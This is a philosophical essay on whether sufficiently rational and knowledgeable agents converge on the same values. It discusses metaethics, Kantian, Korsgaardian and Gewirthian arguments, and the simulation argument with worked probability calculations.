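# Do sufficiently rational and knowledgeable agents converge on the same values?

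## What the convergence claim says

Some philosophers believe that moral disagreement comes from ignorance or poor reasoning, and that agents who overcame both would end up wanting the same things. An agent is anything that has aims and acts on them, whether a human being or a creature from another planet. The strong convergence claim is that all agents, whatever their origin, come to hold the same values and act on them once they know enough and reason well enough. A weak convergence claim is any narrower one, for example that most humans would come to agree on many moral questions under good conditions. The subject belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true.

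Suppose two sisters inherit a valley. A water company wants to buy it for a reservoir, which would supply a town but destroy the only habitat of a rare orchid. The sisters have read the same surveys, accept the same forecasts and catch each other's mistakes in reasoning. One wants the orchid to survive, even if no human ever saw it. The other wants people to live in comfort and sees nothing to regret in the loss of a plant. These are final values, things an agent wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. If the strong claim is true, the sisters cannot differ in this way once both know and reason well enough. At least one of them has overlooked something and would change her mind on finding out. If the claim is false, they may still differ even when neither has overlooked anything.

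Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a disagreement like the sisters' "fundamental". A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would persist between parties who are at least rational, willing to adjust their views to new evidence, and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Many everyday disputes do not meet that standard. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society (Forethought, *Convergence and Compromise*, 2025). Better information could end that dispute even if the strong claim were false. The strong claim rules out fundamental disagreement about values between any agents anywhere.

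### Four links

The claim joins four steps, and a defender needs all of them:

- enough knowledge brings full rationality;
- full rationality brings correct moral judgement;
- correct judgement brings the matching motive;
- the motive governs conduct.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly breaks down a related belief, that any highly intelligent agent would also be moral. According to the paper, this belief depends on three premises, one of which is that agents who know about morality will make decisions only on moral grounds.

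Knowledge does not guarantee rationality. A gambler may know the odds on every spin of a roulette wheel, and know that earlier spins don't affect later ones, and still raise his stake because he feels red is overdue. Faulty reasoning may be his only failure. If he reasoned properly, he might judge well and act on that judgment.

An agent without such lapses could still arrive at a mistaken moral view. For example, two careful people might ask whether they may favour their own children over strangers. One gives great weight to her intuitions about particular cases and concludes that she may, while the other prefers simple principles and concludes that he may not. If the question has a correct answer, one of them is wrong, even though neither has a false belief about the world or contradictory views. Forethought thinks that people could well diverge in this way as they reflect, without making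 any empirical or conceptual mistake. It compares present moral opinion to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a correct moral judgement brings a motive with it. Internalists hold that anyone who comes to judge stealing wrong becomes, other things being equal, more averse to it. Externalists hold that judgement and motive are not necessarily connected. Forethought suggests that people who come to believe they ought to give money to charity, but don't give, may be an example of externalism. Internalism would secure the step from judgement to motive, but it would weaken other steps in the argument for convergence. If moral beliefs change what people want, someone who likes her present aims has a motive to avoid moral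 inquiry. She would then never form the judgement that would change her aims, though she might go on learning about everything else.

Whether agents act on a new moral judgement also depends on what they cared about beforehand. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, she would switch to something else if she learned that it was better. Philosophers call this motive *de dicto*. If she simply wants to help the poor, her motive is *de re*, and learning that something else was better would not change it. Only the *de dicto* motive leads people to do whatever they judge best, and Forethought suspects that few people today have much of it.

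Finally, an agent may have a moral motive but act on a stronger one. A magistrate may want to judge impartially but want even more to keep her son out of prison. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes a general version of this conflict as one of its possibilities. In it, most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that discovers moral facts and is motivated by them, but that part does not fully control what they do. Over time, these beings become, or build, rational agents whose values are a compromise among the parts of their minds. The agents share some moral values, but each also keeps values of its own. They converge considerably, but less than the strong claim requires.

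### Agreement in what, and among whom

Agents can agree in moral belief, in final values or in conduct, and one kind of agreement does not ensure another. How far agents who share moral beliefs can differ in their values depends on one's theory of moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that realists can treat a moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs, while a philosopher who takes moral convictions to be desires will treat it as a conflict of desires that cannot all be satisfied together. For that philosopher, agreement in moral conviction is agreement in desire. For most others, the charity example shows that agents can share a moral belief and still want different things.

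Agreement in conduct is the easiest kind to observe and the least informative. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters will both pay for hospitals, because health serves both goals. Forethought expects such alliances to fail as people become able to pursue their goals more precisely. A life designed purely for pleasure might be unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, which the person who values satisfying preferences would consider a poor result. Pressure can also make people act alike. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage after intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, but their beliefs changed after their conduct did, and not because one side had won an argument.

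The phrase "the same values" is ambiguous. Two people who each want above all not to starve have, in one sense, the same desire, but they will fight over a single loaf. A prediction of harmony requires agents who want the same state of affairs, or at least states that can exist together. It may also require them to agree on fine details. Two people could both accept classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such open questions free parameters, and sees no reason why people who start from different intuitions should answer them all the same way unless there are correct answers to find.

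The range of agents matters as much as the kind of agreement. Dai's first alternative comes close to the strong claim. It holds that there are facts about what one should prefer, that advanced civilisations tend to discover them, and that most intelligent beings therefore share similar preferences. But Dai writes "most", and allows for the occasional paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. A reader of the essay proposed a further position, on which no facts about what to value bind all intelligent beings, but most humans would share similar preferences once they were consistent. Dai replied that this only subdivides the existing list. The difference is large for the present question, because humans have a common ancestry, similar bodies and similar childhoods, which might explain any agreement they reached. Agreement among humans can therefore be strong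 evidence for a weak claim while adding very little support for the strong one.

### What agents ought to do and what they will do

Immanuel Kant is the philosopher most often associated with the idea that immorality is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he held that the supreme principle of morality is a principle of reason that all rational agents must follow whatever they desire, so every immoral act is irrational. This is a claim about what agents ought to do. Kant did think that a *fully* rational agent would necessarily comply, and that a divine will, if there is one, does what is right without any sense of constraint. But humans are only imperfectly rational. Some of their desires conflict with morality, so it takes the form of duties for them, and they often fail in those duties.

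The Kantian prediction goes further than this. It says that sufficiently advanced agents will not commit grave wrongs, because such wrongs are irrational and such agents behave rationally. Kant defended the kind of philosophical thesis on which grave wrongs are irrational, but whether advanced agents behave rationally is a factual question that no analysis of reason or duty can settle. In Kant's own account, humans are rational agents who do not always behave rationally. The prediction is weaker than the strong claim in one respect, since two agents could both refrain from murder while wanting quite different things. It is just as wide in scope, though, because it covers every sufficiently advanced agent.

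### Two kinds of rationality, and the threshold

"Rational" has two meanings here, and an argument for convergence can switch from one to the other. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to the ends an agent already has. Substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons for or against having particular ends, if such reasons exist. Thomas Hobbes derived moral requirements from instrumental rationality, as rules for satisfying one's desires. Kant accepted that reason includes instrumental principles but argued that it also includes a moral principle that does not depend on desire.

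If "rational" means instrumentally rational, both sisters may already be as rational as anyone can be. Each knows how to get what she wants, and that skill gives neither a reason to want something else. It is then hard to see how full rationality brings correct moral judgement. On the substantive reading that step is much easier, because an agent that responds to every reason for having one end or another will respond to the moral reasons, if they exist. But a defender of the strong claim must then explain, without changing the sense of "rational", why an agent that knows a great deal and is superb at prediction and planning would also respond to reasons for having particular ends. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence, in roughly the instrumental sense, could be combined with more or less any final goal.

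Dai considers one intermediate position, that there are no facts about what everyone should value but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent preferences. Rationality would then involve more than choosing means to ends, but two agents who began with different emotions could both follow the correct procedure and finish with different values.

The strong claim also needs a knowledge threshold, the level of knowledge and reasoning skill beyond which agents converge. Its defenders must be able to specify that level without mentioning the agents' values. If they conclude that an agent knows too little just because she still disagrees, the claim becomes true by definition and predicts nothing about her. An acceptable threshold would refer to things that an observer can check independently of the agents' values, such as knowledge of non-moral facts,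 accuracy in prediction and freedom from contradiction. A threshold of complete knowledge would meet this requirement, but no actual agent would ever reach it.

The route to the threshold may matter too. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an essay that tries to turn disputes about moral truth into questions for psychology, asks whether some series of arguments would lead all humans to the same values, and whether there is only one such series. If people would accept other arguments just as readily, and those arguments would lead them to different values, then convergence is possible but not assured. Dai takes seriously the possibility that the outcome of a person's reflection depends on the order in which she met the arguments, or even on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she began. The strong claim requires every acceptable route to end at the same values.

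### Moral facts without convergence, and convergence without moral facts

The convergence claim is distinct from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Hassan defines realism as the view that moral judgements are true or false, that at least some are true, and that their truth does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. Many philosophers have connected the two questions by arguing that realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. Hassan names thirteen of them, including J. L. Mackie and Derek Parfit.

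The definition of moral realism does not imply that people will agree about morality. Most realists add that people can know some of the moral facts, but Hassan treats this as an addition rather than part of the view. A fact can exist without inquirers ever agreeing on it, as with the number of hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died. McGrath, in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that there is no reason to think realists must accept any substantial convergence thesis, and that they are committed only to trivial ones. (One trivial thesis would be that people who know all the moral facts agree about them.) The point is clearest for what Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, calls Robust Realism, the view that moral truths are perfectly objective and not identical with natural facts of any kind. On this view, it would take a further argument to show that an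 agent who had learned every natural fact had thereby learned any moral fact.

Realists who give up convergence face a serious problem in the theory of meaning. If two people would disagree forever about which acts are wrong, it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by "wrong". *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how such speakers refer to the same property without relying on agreement under ideal conditions. Failing to solve this problem would leave a gap in the realist's theory, but it would not prove that all agents will agree.

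Whether people share a moral belief is a separate question from whether they are motivated to act on it. Forethought thinks people are more likely to share accurate moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but that the correct view would then probably seem strange or even alien to most people, making them less inclined to act on it.

Agreement also doesn't establish that there are moral facts. Hassan describes an experiment, published by Muzafer Sherif in 1936, in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only appeared to move. Alone, they reported very different movements. When they had to describe what they saw to a group, their reports became more similar, and Hassan suggests that they were afraid of standing out. Bernard Williams granted that human beings might one day converge in ethics, but denied that this could be correctly explained by how things actually are, as convergence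 in science can be. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that whether people would converge and whether moral realism is true are separate questions. A follower of Kant who rejects realism may agree with a realist that all humans would converge after enough reflection, while a follower of David Hume who rejects realism for other reasons may agree with a different realist that they never would.

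Some evidence would still bear on both questions. If beings with unrelated origins independently reasoned their way to the same values, one explanation would be that they had all discovered moral facts. Another would be constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. Agreement within one species, whose members can persuade, imitate and frighten one another, is much weaker evidence for either explanation.

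## How few exceptions a prediction about all advanced agents can allow

Predictions differ in how many exceptions they allow. The prediction that most countries will abolish the death penalty can be true even if a few keep it, but a single release would falsify the prediction that nobody will ever release a particular virus. A weak convergence claim may support a forecast about advanced agents that allows many exceptions. A forecast that a handful of exceptions would falsify, such as the forecast that every superintelligent AI will be benevolent, requires a claim about as broad as the strong one.

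### The simulation argument

The simulation argument is a useful case because one can calculate how many exceptions are too many. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a draft of an article he published in 2003, assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. He calls a civilisation posthuman if it has acquired most of the technology that physical laws permit. Such a civilisation could run a great many ancestor simulations, which are simulations of its own history detailed enough for the people in them to have experiences like ours. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, repeat his estimate that one planet's resources could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of their processing power for one second.

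Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

- humanity is very likely to go extinct before it becomes posthuman;
- any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor simulations;
- we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument does not establish which of its three propositions are true. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that there is no very strong evidence for or against any of them, and that many people who find one of them obvious are overconfident.

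According to Bostrom's draft, the proposition that posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their ancestors requires "a fairly strong form of convergence among the courses of advanced civilizations". Bostrom (2009) restates the proposition as a strong convergence in which almost all technologically mature civilisations lose interest in creating such simulations.

One cause Bostrom considers is that advanced civilisations might all come to recognise an ethical prohibition on ancestor simulations, because of the suffering of the people inside them. But he says it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think it very good that ours exists. He adds that even if every civilisation agreed it was immoral, each would also need a way to stop members who wanted to do it anyway. The other cause he considers is that desires might change. Posthumans might learn nothing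 from such simulations, and might find direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres a more efficient source of pleasure. Either way, he infers, posthuman societies would contain practically no wealthy individuals who have human-like desires and are free to act on them.

### Counting the exceptions

Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, q the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. Suppose that H people live in an average civilisation before it becomes posthuman, and that each simulation contains H people too. For each civilisation there are then, on average, H people outside simulations and pqN × H people inside them. H cancels out, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

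f = pqN / (pqN + 1).

Bostrom adds a principle of indifference, under which someone who cannot tell from her experience whether she is in a simulation should take f as the probability that she is.

Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that one posthuman civilisation in a thousand runs ancestor simulations, and that each of those runs a million. Then pqN is 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f is 100/101, or about 0.99. Although 99.9% of posthuman civilisations refrain, about 99% of people live in simulations. With the same p and N, other values of q give these results:

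| Share of posthuman civilisations that simulate (q) | Simulated people per unsimulated person (pqN) | Fraction of people in simulations (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.091 |

So most people live outside simulations only if q is below 1 in 100,000. If N were larger, q would have to be smaller.

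The formula assumes that civilisations which run simulations have about as many people before becoming posthuman as civilisations which don't. Bostrom and Kulczycki found that the original argument fails without some assumption of this kind. For example, if one civilisation dies out after 900 billion people have lived, and another becomes posthuman after only one billion and simulates its history 100 times, the formula puts 98% of people in simulations, but the true figure is about 10%. Exceptions can therefore be more common than the table allows if they arise only in unusually small civilisations. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One assumes that the difference in average population is less than astronomical, for example no more than a factor of a million. The other counts only people at a similar point in history to ours, such as those born close to the invention of the first fast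 computer processor, because a civilisation that lasts longer need not contain more of them.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, object that the formula leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the world around each person, including that person's computers. If simulated civilisations run simulations of their own, the physical computer at the bottom has to run them all. Their equations imply that if each simulated operation takes ten physical ones, more than 90% of people live outside simulations, however much computing power there is. Bostrom, replying to a related objection, says that simulators could stop simulated civilisations from using so much power, or end the simulations soon after the civilisations began to. The small tolerance in the table therefore depends on simulators doing something of this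 kind. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard accept that, on the simple formula, infrequent breaches of a law or taboo would make the simulated share non-negligible.

### The chance that nobody deviates

If there are a thousand posthuman civilisations, a share of 1 in 1,000 is a single civilisation. If each of n civilisations independently has a chance r of running ancestor simulations, the chance that none does is (1 − r)^n. For r = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one does. With 10,000 civilisations, the chance that all refrain drops to about 1 in 22,000. For a 95% chance that a thousand civilisations all refrain, each could have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of running simulations.

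The relevant n may be much larger than the number of civilisations. If one rich enthusiast can run the simulations, every such person is another possible exception, unless the civilisation can enforce a ban. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, allows that the technology might eventually become so trivial that individuals could decide for themselves whether to use it. He replies that the same is true of nuclear weapons and other dangerous inventions, so a civilisation that could not restrain its members would probably have destroyed itself already. This is a reason to expect surviving civilisations to have some control over individuals, but hardly control reliable to 1 part in 100,000, particularly over an activity that does not harm neighbouring civilisations.

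Confidence in convergence also has to be very high. Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that a small chance of very many simulations can be enough to make it likely that one lives in a simulation. Suppose a woman considers what to expect if she is not in a simulation. She gives a 99% chance to there never being any simulated people in circumstances like hers, and a 1% chance to there being 100,000 of them for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 to 1, and on Thomas's argument the odds that she is simulated are at least that high. If the second possibility is true, she is 100,000 times as likely to be simulated as not, which outweighs the low probability she gave it. The expected ratio would fall below one only if she gave that possibility less than 1 chance in 100,000.

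Thomas relies on the same indifference between people one might be, and on the premise that nothing else one knows is strong evidence against being simulated. He does not defend in detail the claim that the expected ratio is high. But if his argument works, someone who is 99% sure that advanced agents converge on an ethical prohibition is still not sure enough to rule out living in a simulation.

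### When agents reason alike

A defender of the Kantian prediction can object that the 37% figure depends on civilisations choosing independently. A thousand competent mathematicians who check the same valid proof do not each have an independent chance of rejecting it. Similarly, if an argument from reason alone shows that running ancestor simulations is gravely wrong, agents who follow the argument will all refrain. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that there is such an argument and that every advanced agent will act on it. The forecaster should then be at least 90% confident that all thousand civilisations will refrain, and this minimum doesn't fall as the number of civilisations grows.

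The objection to assuming independence is correct, but without that assumption the forecast depends entirely on one argument. Each additional civilisation no longer adds a separate risk, but if any of the four links from knowledge to conduct fails, it may fail for every civilisation at once. The remaining 10% chance is also large by Thomas's standard. If there would be 1,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one in that case, the expected ratio is still 100 to 1.

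A shared argument also doesn't remove every independent risk. Mathematicians make mistakes, and Kant thought that imperfectly rational agents often fail to do what reason requires. If the forecaster is 90% confident that the argument is sound and that all agents accept it, but each of 1,000 civilisations has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a lapse, the chance that all refrain is 0.9 × 0.37, or about 33%.

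If Bostrom's doubt is right and creating a human race is good, agents who reason alike might instead all decide to run ancestor simulations. Correlation between their reasoning makes agreement more likely but doesn't determine what they agree on. The strong claim is that agents of unrelated origins would follow the same reasoning about their ends, so its defender cannot assume this in order to set the calculation aside.

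### Fear of being shut down

Agents can also share a reason not to run simulations without sharing any morality. Greene points out that every computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on a computer outside it. Simulations within simulations could multiply until that computer ran out of capacity, and its operators could most easily fix this by shutting down the programs responsible. A civilisation that might itself be inside a simulation therefore risks destruction if it starts running simulations of its own.

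Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past life. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program herself, to prevent unlimited nesting. Margaret cannot tell from the inside whether she is the original or a copy. He gives running the program a value of 1 if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and gives refraining a value of 0. Since her copies have the same reasons she does, her choice is evidence about theirs. If she decides to run the program, the original Margaret probably ran it too, in which case nearly all Margarets are copies. If her decision to run it makes it 99% likely that she is a copy, the expected value of running it is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so she should refrain.

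That calculation uses evidential decision theory, which assesses an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Causal decision theory assesses an act only by what it would cause, and it gives Margaret no stable answer. The more certain she becomes that she will run the program, the more certain she should be that running it would kill her, but running it seems safer as she becomes more certain that she won't. Greene reports that some causal decision theorists would therefore recommend neither option, though he and others find running the program intuitively irrational. So even prudent advanced agents may not all make the same choice unless they also agree on a decision theory.

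For real civilisations, Greene adds the premise that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He argues that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would cause a giant implosion, the work would have continued only if the benefits were extreme. The premise depends on how agents value survival and knowledge, and Greene says that rejecting it would take a significant change in basic human values. Given such values, instrumental rationality is enough to deter both kind and cruel agents from running dangerous experiments.

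Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, uses the same danger to argue that posthuman civilisations will very probably not run ancestor simulations. One objection is that real civilisations are reckless, as humans are about climate change and nuclear weapons. Harris replies that in those cases a state may gain by doing something that would harm everyone if every state did it, whereas a civilisation that might be simulated has a reason not to run ancestor simulations whatever others do. He adds that a civilisation that has survived long enough to run them has shown that it responds at least somewhat to threats to its existence.

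Harris argues that no civilisation can safely dismiss the danger that its own simulation will be the one that overloads the system. If it were sound for one civilisation to dismiss the danger, he reasons, it would be sound for all of them, yet some really are in danger because computing resources are finite.

The inference from one civilisation to all is hasty. In a lottery with a million tickets, each holder can reasonably conclude that she will almost certainly lose, although one of them will win. Likewise, each civilisation could reasonably judge its own danger to be tiny, although a few are in great danger. If they all have the same evidence, they should all estimate the same small risk. Whether that risk is enough to deter them depends on what they stand to gain from simulating and how much they want to survive. Harris gives other reasons to think the risk is larger than it looks. A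 civilisation's simulated people might create the simulation that overloads the system, or nervous simulators further down might end any simulation whose inhabitants began running their own. These reasons are better than the inference from one civilisation to all, but they do not make the risk equal for every civilisation.

Civilisations may also disagree about what an overload would do to them. Bostrom notes that simulators could end a simulation without ending the individuals in it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that an overloaded simulation might only slow down, which nobody inside could detect. A civilisation that expected this would have little to fear. Greene argues that substantial modifications would make a simulation useless for studying history, but a uniform slowdown would not change the simulated history and would only make the simulators wait longer for it.

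Harris limits his conclusion to beings who care about their own survival and are unsure whether they are in a simulation. A great many possible agents with otherwise opposed values meet both conditions, so the prudential route is much less demanding than the moral one. But the conclusion does not cover a civilisation that is confident it lives outside any simulation, or one that would accept its own destruction to learn about its past. If one posthuman civilisation in a thousand were like either of these, q would be 0.001, and on the figures used above 99% of people would live in simulations.

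## Arguments that reason alone commits every agent to morality

The danger of being shut down gives a reason only to agents who want to survive. Kant and several later philosophers looked for reasons that apply to an agent whatever it wants. They argued that anyone who thinks about what to do is already committed to morality, so a wrongdoer contradicts himself. If such an argument works, it establishes the link from full rationality to correct moral judgement, one of the four links in the strong claim, for agents of every origin.

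### Kant and the law of a free will

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant starts from the idea of a rational will and argues for the categorical imperative: act only on maxims that you can will as universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, including its purpose, such as "I will exercise every morning to stay healthy".

1. An agent who deliberates must think of itself as free. It decides whether to act on a desire, and does not just wait to see which desire wins.
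2. A will makes things happen, and whatever makes things happen does so according to some law. A will without any principle would act for no reason.
3. Nothing outside a free will can impose its law, and for this purpose the agent's own desires count as outside it.
4. The will must therefore give itself a law. Because no desire can dictate what the law says, the only requirement left is that the agent's maxims have the form of a law, which means that they could hold for everyone.
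5. That requirement is the categorical imperative.

Kant applies the principle to a man who needs money and can borrow it only by promising to repay it by a certain date, which he knows he can never do. His maxim is to borrow whenever he is short of money and promise repayment, knowing that it will never come. To test the maxim, he imagines that everyone in need acts on it. Lenders would then stop believing such promises. His plan works only if the lender believes him, so he cannot consistently will both the plan and a world in which it always fails. Kant's objection is that the man relies on other people's honesty while exempting himself from it, not that such a world would be unpleasant.

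The result depends on how one describes the maxim. Suppose a man decides to make only one false promise in his life, when he will gain the most from it. If everybody did the same, most promises would still be honest and lenders would go on lending. Kantians can dismiss details that play no part in his decision, such as his name or the day of the week, but they can't dismiss the limit to a single lie on those grounds, because he chose it to protect his reputation.

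Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, finds a more basic gap in Kant's argument. The argument shows that a free will needs a law, but it doesn't settle whose interests the law must take into account. Someone who always acts on the desire of the moment follows a law, and an egoist who looks after her own interests over a whole life does too. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative from what she calls the moral law, under which a maxim is acceptable only if every rational being could accept it as part of a workable scheme of cooperation. She thinks it takes a further argument to get from the categorical imperative to the moral law.

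Kant admitted that analyzing moral concepts can show only what the supreme principle of morality would be if there is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then had to rule out that morality is an illusion, and for this he relied on the position that creatures with rational wills are autonomous, meaning that they give themselves the law that binds them. The encyclopedia concludes that this seems to fall short of what someone who doubts that she has any reason to be moral would want, and that Kant does not appear to have been writing mainly for such a person.

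### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard offers her further argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, which grew out of lectures she gave in Cambridge in 1992.

1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To act after stepping back, a person has to endorse the impulse. She does this in the light of a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as friend, psychiatrist or citizen.
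3. She could give up many of these identities, but she cannot do without any. She would then have no reasons, and a reflective being without reasons could not act.
4. Her need for a practical identity comes from being a reflective animal, which is what Korsgaard means here by being human. If she treats any of her roles as a source of reasons, she implicitly treats her humanity as important.
5. Anyone who values anything must therefore value her own humanity.
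6. People can share reasons, so she must value the humanity of others too.

Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, holds that when we take the things that are good for us to be good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

Valuing something may not require valuing whatever makes one value it. A man may want revenge only because he is angry, and act on that desire, without thinking that his anger is worth anything. Korsgaard replies that humanity is not like a passing mood. On her account of reasons, a person who asks whether it really matters that animals like her live by their practical identities, and answers no, loses all her reasons. But someone who thinks that his children's happiness gives him reasons by itself, whatever he thinks of his own nature, can answer no without giving up those reasons. Korsgaard rejects his view because she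 thinks realists about reasons merely assert that such reasons exist, so her argument succeeds only if her case against realism does.

### Gewirth on claiming a right

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to do without any theory of identity. He asked what an agent with any purpose at all must accept to avoid contradicting itself.

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose, which I must regard as good enough to pursue.
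2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue it.
3. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must claim a right to them. If I denied having the right, I would have to accept that others may take from me what I say I must have.
5. My ground for the claim can only be that I am an agent with purposes. If I cited something narrower, such as my talent, I would have to admit that I would lose the right without it, although I would need freedom and well-being just as much.
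6. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth concluded that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own. The last step of his argument is valid, because if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, every other agent has that right too.

The problem arises earlier, when the agent moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. Bernard Williams objected in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can want others to leave him alone without laying down any rule for them. A burglar picking a lock needs his hands free and will fight anyone who tries to tie them, but he need not think the householder would do wrong by tying them. He accepts that she "may" tie him up, in the sense that he recognises no rule against it, but he can still do everything in his power to stop her.

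Gewirth could start from the weaker claim that the burglar has a reason to protect his own freedom. Everyone else then has a reason to protect their own freedom. But this doesn't give the burglar a reason to protect anyone else's.

### A defence of the Formula of Humanity

Kant's Formula of Humanity, the second version of his principle, requires treating anyone's humanity always as an end in itself and never merely as a means. Humanity here is roughly the capacity to choose one's ends. *On the Practical Irrational of Immorality* (2018) argues that every autonomous agent must accept the formula, whatever its aims.

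Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill had interpreted "using someone merely as a means" as treating her in a way she could not consent to. A lender, for instance, cannot consent to a false promise of repayment, because the deception works only if she doesn't know about it. The 2018 essay accepts that for every wrong act there is somebody who could not rationally consent to it, but argues that the act is wrong for the same reason that consenting would be irrational, not because consent is irrational. On the essay's account, I use you merely as a means if my action would commit me, were I fully reflective and articulate, to judging my end more valuable than your humanity.

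The argument that this is irrational has four premises.

1. To act autonomously, an agent must be able to explain what it is doing and why, in a way that makes the agent itself the source of the action.
2. The explanation has to cite what the agent judges to be good. I cross the room because it would be good to have a glass of water, but I can then ask why that would be good. The questions end only at something good in itself.
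3. The only thing that can end them is the value of rational agency.
4. If one thing gives other things their value, nobody can make up for losing it by getting more of them. If money is worth having only because it helps people to be happy, it makes no sense to give up one's happiness for money.

Suppose a man gets his neighbour to mend his roof by falsely promising to repair the neighbour's cars. He treats the neighbour's rational agency, his power to decide for himself, as worth less than a roof. But according to the essay, the roof is worth having only because rational agency is valuable. If the man thought everything through, he would contradict himself, judging both that rational agency is beyond price and that his neighbour's is worth less than a roof.

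Few people who make false promises think this far, so few of them hold contradictory beliefs. The essay argues that the man with the roof is still irrational, because he could not add all the consequences of his beliefs without contradicting himself. Someone who sees a hummingbird in a tree also doesn't draw countless trivial consequences of that belief, but she is not at fault, because she could add them without contradiction.

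All this depends on the claim that only the value of rational agency, wherever it occurs, can end the series of questions. The essay supports the claim by saying that reason looks for general grounds, and that nobody can reasonably think an outcome good for himself and bad for you "simply because it's me". An egoist can agree and still hold that each person's agency gives value, for that person, to that person's ends. This principle is completely general and explains why he cares about his roof, but it doesn't imply that his neighbour's agency has any value for him. The essay also leaves for later work the task of showing that every kind of immorality violates the formula, and it does not claim to have established that reason demands morality as a whole.

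### Whether one agent's reasons are reasons for another

Korsgaard accepts that I can value my own agency and not yours without being inconsistent. Consistency can require me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but we might each act on our own reasons and remain at odds forever. She adds that even if an argument from consistency worked, it would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you well, whereas she wants to show that I owe it to you.

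Korsgaard turns instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, one whose words refer to sensations that the speaker could never communicate. If "S" means whatever sensation makes me feel like saying "S", I can never use the word wrongly, and so it has no meaning. On her reading, meaning something by a word requires a rule that I could break, and if I can bind myself by a rule, I must be able to bind another person in the same way. She thinks reasons are also rules that people can break, so they cannot be essentially private either.

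Korsgaard finds the same openness in ordinary life. People can almost never hear words in a language they know as mere noise, and someone who hears her name called must either stop or ignore the caller. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, Korsgaard thinks the natural description is that they reason together towards a shared decision. An egoist would instead say that each privately works out what suits him and announces it, until their announcements happen to match.

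An egoist may reply that humans are simply very susceptible to each other's pressure. Korsgaard answers with a case in which one stranger is tormenting another, and the victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think his own tormentor obliged to stop. If his reason is that he is a person, he has to accept that other people can oblige him in the same way. He could avoid this conclusion only by refusing to see himself as one person among others, and Korsgaard thinks he gave up that option when he understood what the victim said.

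Critics have attacked this argument heavily, and one problem is that "public" can mean two things. A reason may be public because others can understand it, or because it is a reason for them too. Two collectors bidding for the same violin can each understand why the other wants it without thereby gaining a reason to let the other win. Wittgenstein's argument, if sound, rules out reasons that nobody else could ever understand, but the collectors understand each other's reasons.

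The tormentor also has an answer that Korsgaard does not allow for. He can truthfully say that he would hate such treatment and do all he could to escape it, but would not think the other person was obliged to stop. This is the same reply the burglar gave Gewirth. It may be rare among humans, who resent injuries easily. But the strong claim covers agents of every origin, and a creature that evolved without resentment could give this answer sincerely.

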